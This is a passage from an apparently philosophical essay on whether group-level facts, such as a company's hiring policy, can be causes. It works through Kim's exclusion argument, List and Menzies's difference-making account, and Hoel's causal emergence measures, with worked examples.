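Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit tried to explain how the policy could matter even if it did not produce the result. *Program Explanation* (2024), a reissue of a 1990 essay, rejects the assumption that a property is causally relevant only if it is causally efficacious, meaning that it helps to produce the effect. In one of their examples, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break it, but the boiling makes it practically certain that some molecule will. In their terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack.

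The policy would work in the same way. Dana and Owen did what was needed, but the policy meant that somebody would do it. If Dana had been on leave, her deputy would have placed the advertisement. A report of what Dana did in March leaves out this fact, which a person would need to judge whether the company will have a night inspector after Dana leaves.

Kim thinks this concedes his main point. For him, a property that programs for an effect without producing it is an epiphenomenon, which may carry information about the real causes but causes nothing itself. Jackson and Pettit's account can therefore show that the policy explains something, but not that it is a cause in the same sense as Owen's decision.

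### Causes as difference-makers

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies reject step 4 on the basis of their account of causation. They argue that a cause makes a difference to its effect, meaning that in all relevantly similar situations, the effect is present when the cause is present and absent when the cause is absent.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color is enough to make the pigeon peck. But if the target had not been crimson, it would probably have been another shade of red and the pigeon would still have pecked, so the target's redness made the difference.

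A medical example shows how the two conditions rule out causes that are too vague or too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because 100 would not have cured her. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because 200 would also have worked. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions.

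Two different effects in the hiring case have different causes by this test.

| | Effect: someone takes the post | Effect: Lena takes the post |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring policy | Makes the difference. Without it the post would have stayed empty. | Makes no difference. The same policy could have brought in Tomas. |
| Owen's preference for Lena | Makes no difference. Otherwise he would have picked Tomas or Ruth. | Makes the difference. |

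In the first column, the group-level fact makes the difference and the individual-level fact does not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. The second column shows upwards exclusion, the kind Kim had in mind. So when the exclusion principle is stated in terms of difference-making, it can rule out the individual-level cause and keep the group-level one.

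In other cases, both levels make a difference. Suppose the company has the policy but only Dana follows it. If she were a little less conscientious, the post would stay empty, and without the policy she would not have advertised it. Both the policy and her conscientiousness then pass the test. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level cause can coexist in this way with the lower-level fact that realises it only if the effect would disappear when the higher-level cause was realised slightly differently. If anybody in Dana's job would have advertised the post, the policy still makes a difference but her conscientiousness does not. Which level contains the cause is therefore a factual question, and a manager could learn a good deal about it by seeing whether posts still get advertised when Dana is away.

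List and Menzies take their leading scientific example from neuroscience. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys and used the average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different patterns of individual firing give the same average rate. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach and the exact firing pattern did not, because another pattern for the same intention would have led to the same movement.

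The result depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If Owen had not preferred Lena, he would presumably have preferred someone else, but one could also imagine that he disliked all three applicants and appointed nobody. List and Menzies accept that the choice of similar situations varies with context and between sciences. *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, a commentary on a related paper of theirs, questions some of their conclusions about causal autonomy.

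Kim replies that by causation he means producing or generating an effect, which is a stronger notion. List and Menzies answer that nobody has made this notion clear. If producing an effect just means being reliably sufficient for it, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not getting pregnant. Kim could say that a process leads from Owen's decision to Lena's first shift, but none leads from the pill to the absence of a pregnancy. In that sense, Owen produced the result and the policy did not. Kim and his critics may be describing two different relations that people call causing.

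The comparison between the policy and Owen's preference may also be unfair to individualists, because it sets a general fact about the company against a very specific fact about one man. An individualist could cite a general fact too, such as that whoever worked in the personnel office and whoever managed inspection would have been willing to fill the post. This makes the difference as well as the policy does, and Watkins explicitly allowed for anonymous individuals. Lukes could then reply that "whoever managed inspection" is a role in a company, so the individualist is still citing the policy in other words. The case for difference-making shows that a good explanation should leave out Dana's and Owen's particular traits, but not that what remains is a fact about the company rather than about its people.

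### Measuring the strength of a cause

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, tried to answer this question quantitatively. They proposed that causal relationships can be stronger in a coarse description of a system than in a detailed one, and called this causal emergence. Unlike weak emergence, causal emergence does not depend on how hard the system's behaviour is to derive.

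Their measure is effective information. An imaginary experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the average number of bits the first state gives about the second. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and three bits settle one with eight. The measure is high when each state reliably leads to a different next state, and low when states lead to random results or when many lead to the same one.

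*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with eight states that fits a simplified version of the night inspector's job. In this version, the company draws lots for the job every month among the same seven qualified people, including whoever holds it now. If the company abolishes the post, it stays abolished. The post therefore has eight possible states, one for each person and one for "abolished".

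The experimenter sets each state one time in eight. A month later, the post is abolished with probability 1/8, and each of the seven people holds it with probability 7/8 × 1/7, which is also 1/8. With eight equally likely outcomes, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If she knows that the post started out abolished, no uncertainty remains. If she knows that Lena or any other person held it, seven outcomes are equally likely, and log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, remain. The average over all eight starting states is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits. So

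effective information = 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

Grouping the seven people into a single state, "held", leaves two states, held and abolished, and the experimenter sets each half the time. A held post is always still held a month later, and an abolished post is always still abolished. The starting state therefore determines which of two equally likely outcomes occurs, so the effective information is 1 bit.

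Hoel concludes that the coarse description captures causal structure that the detailed one misses, or, in his words, that "the macro beats the micro". The detailed description could in principle distinguish up to 3 bits, but because of the lottery it uses only 18% of that, about 0.54 bits. The coarse one could distinguish only 1 bit and uses all of it. With 70 qualified people instead of seven, the detailed figure would fall to about 0.11 bits and the coarse one would still be 1. Hoel does not deny that the coarse description supervenes on the detailed one, so his conclusion requires no causes beyond those in the detailed description.

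### Where the extra half bit comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson traces the gain to "a normalization issue". He points out that the experimenter leaves the post abolished one time in eight in the first calculation and half the time in the second. The table shows what happens if she does so equally often in both.

| What the experimenter does | Eight states | Two states |
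|---|---|---|
| Sets each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Sets "held" and "abolished" equally often, sharing "held" equally among the seven people | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In each row, the two descriptions are equally informative. Hoel's comparison takes the first figure from the top row and the second from the bottom row. Aaronson adds that someone who knows the detailed state can always work out the coarse one, but not the other way round. The detailed state is therefore always at least as useful for predicting what comes next.

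Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code, which lets a message get through a noisy channel intact. A spy could send messages by deciding who holds the post, which her contact reads a month later. If she uses the seven names as seven signals, the lottery scrambles them. If she uses only "held" and "abolished", every message gets through. But she could also use "Lena" for one message and "abolished" for the other, and the contact would read any name as the first message. The detailed system can therefore carry this one bit without the coarse description, and Hoel says that a system's "causal capacity", as he calls it, is at most the channel's capacity.

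Hoel replies in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) that each description should have its own experiments. To find out what a light switch does, people flip it up and down equally often, without weighting the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each. This is a good reason to try "held" and "abolished" equally often to learn what abolishing the post does. But an experimenter who records each inspector's name can follow the same plan and will also find 1 bit. The half bit reflects the choice of experiment, and the company does not seem to have any causal influence that the names leave out.

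Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to Hoel's grouping of states that have different effects. The objection doesn't apply to the lottery, where which of the seven people holds the post now doesn't affect next month's draw. But Hoel's measure can also favour grouping states that behave differently. In another of his examples, seven states have different chances of leading to one another, and the coarse description still scores higher, at 1 bit to 0.81.

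Suppose three of the seven inspectors are careful and catch 90% of flawed blades, while the other four are careless and catch 20%. The average catch rate across all seven is 50%, although no inspector catches 50%. If the company always appointed a careful one, the rate would be 90%. Filling the post therefore has no single effect on flawed blades until we know whom the company appoints. Eberhardt and Lee give the example of total cholesterol, whose effect on heart disease depends on the proportions of its two main kinds. They consider Hoel's rule of averaging over the underlying states with equal weight entirely ad hoc.

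According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later researchers have amended the measure to meet such criticism. A coarse description must now also predict the detailed states to a set accuracy. By this standard, grouping loses no information in the lottery, because knowing that Lena holds the post doesn't predict next month's holder any better than knowing that somebody holds it. In the case of the careful and careless inspectors, grouping would lose information about the blades.

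Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that effective information supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence, which concerns what investigators can learn and not what exists. In the hiring case, the policy would be useful to know about and experiment with, but that would not make it an additional cause.

### The 2025 revision

Hoel's revised theory replaces effective information with two simpler quantities, sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. He averages each over all the transitions a system can make, adds the two averages and subtracts one, so that the maximum score is 1.

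In the lottery, if Lena holds the post this month, Tomas has a 1/7 chance of holding it next month, so her holding it has a sufficiency of 1/7 for that effect. If she did not hold it now, his chance would be about 0.12, so her holding it has a necessity of about 0.88. The detailed description scores 1/7 overall. The coarse description scores 1, because "held" always leads to "held" and nothing else does.

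This time the gap remains even when the experimenter uses the same plan for both descriptions. If she sets "held" and "abolished" equally often in each, the detailed score rises to a little over a half, well short of 1. Hoel stresses that causal emergence appears in the revised theory under a range of assumptions about the experiments.

But the detailed description loses most of its score because it doesn't predict which person will hold the post, which the coarse one doesn't have to do. Suppose we use both descriptions only to predict whether somebody will hold it next month. Lena's holding it now has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of only 1/7, because somebody would still hold the post in six of its other seven states. "Held" has a sufficiency and a necessity of 1. The coarse cause is still better, because someone else in Lena's place would have had the same effect. This remaining advantage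 is List and Menzies's second condition expressed as a number.

That is a real advantage for an explanation, but it does not favour groups over individuals as such. "One of these seven people holds the post" describes the same coarse state as "held", and it is a statement about individuals. Hoel's theory compares more and less detailed descriptions of any system, whether or not the coarse one uses social terms.

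Hoel also thinks that the revision deals with Kim's argument better than the original did. In the earlier theory, only the description with the most effective information counted, so a coarse description could exclude the detailed one. In the revision, each level of detail counts for what it adds. In the lottery, the detailed description would receive 1/7 of the total score, and the steps that merge the seven names into one state would share the other 6/7. Dividing the score this way requires choosing an order in which to merge the states, and Hoel acknowledges that the theory does not yet combine the results of different orders.

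Hoel also acknowledges that causal emergence disappears if each detailed state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. The lottery is random only because our list of eight states leaves out how the slips of paper lie in the box. With enough detail, the next draw might be predictable. Hoel responds that only a model of the entire universe could remove all such uncertainty, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. So the score measures what a description contributes relative to a particular list of states, and a researcher has to decide how detailed that list should be.

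### Rival measures and real organisations

In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) connect emergence with information about a system's future that its parts, taken separately, do not provide.

Suppose Owen and another manager, Priya, decide independently each month whether to claim a new inspector for their own section, and each does so half the time. If exactly one of them makes a claim, the inspector starts work in that manager's section. If both do, they quarrel and nobody starts, and if neither does, the offer lapses. Someone who knows only one manager's decision still gives the inspector an even chance of starting. Someone who knows both decisions can tell whether the inspector starts, so together the decisions provide one bit of information about this that neither provides alone.

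This measures how far an outcome depends on the combination of members' behaviour, much like Wimsatt's tests for interaction between parts. It does not show that anything beyond the two managers and the rule affects the outcome, since the bit comes from combining the managers' decisions. Hoel objects that such measures depend on how the parts usually behave and not only on what causes what. If Owen always made a claim, Priya's decision alone would determine the outcome, and the extra information from the pair would fall to zero, even though the rule had not changed.

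Hoel lists applications of his original theory to cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life), brain scans and gene networks, but not to organisations. The 2025 review *Emergence*, which ranges from physics to sociology, describes a study by Klein and colleagues of protein networks in more than 1,800 species. The study found that causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

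Effective information would be difficult to calculate for a whole company. The calculation needs the probability of every transition from every state, including states the company has never been in. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million possible states. Even the eight states of the night post can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the number rises steeply as states are added. Company records show which states followed which, but not what would have happened if someone had put the company into a different state.

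A small part of an organisation would be easier to study. A retail chain with several hundred similar shops could introduce the hiring policy in half of them, chosen at random, and record each month which posts are empty. It could also move personnel staff between shops. If posts stayed filled under the policy regardless of who ran the personnel desk, and stood empty for longer without it, the policy would come close to passing List and Menzies's test. If the results instead changed as particular staff moved between shops, those staff would explain the difference. If posts stayed filled only where certain staff worked under the policy, both would matter, as in the company where Dana is the only one who bothers.
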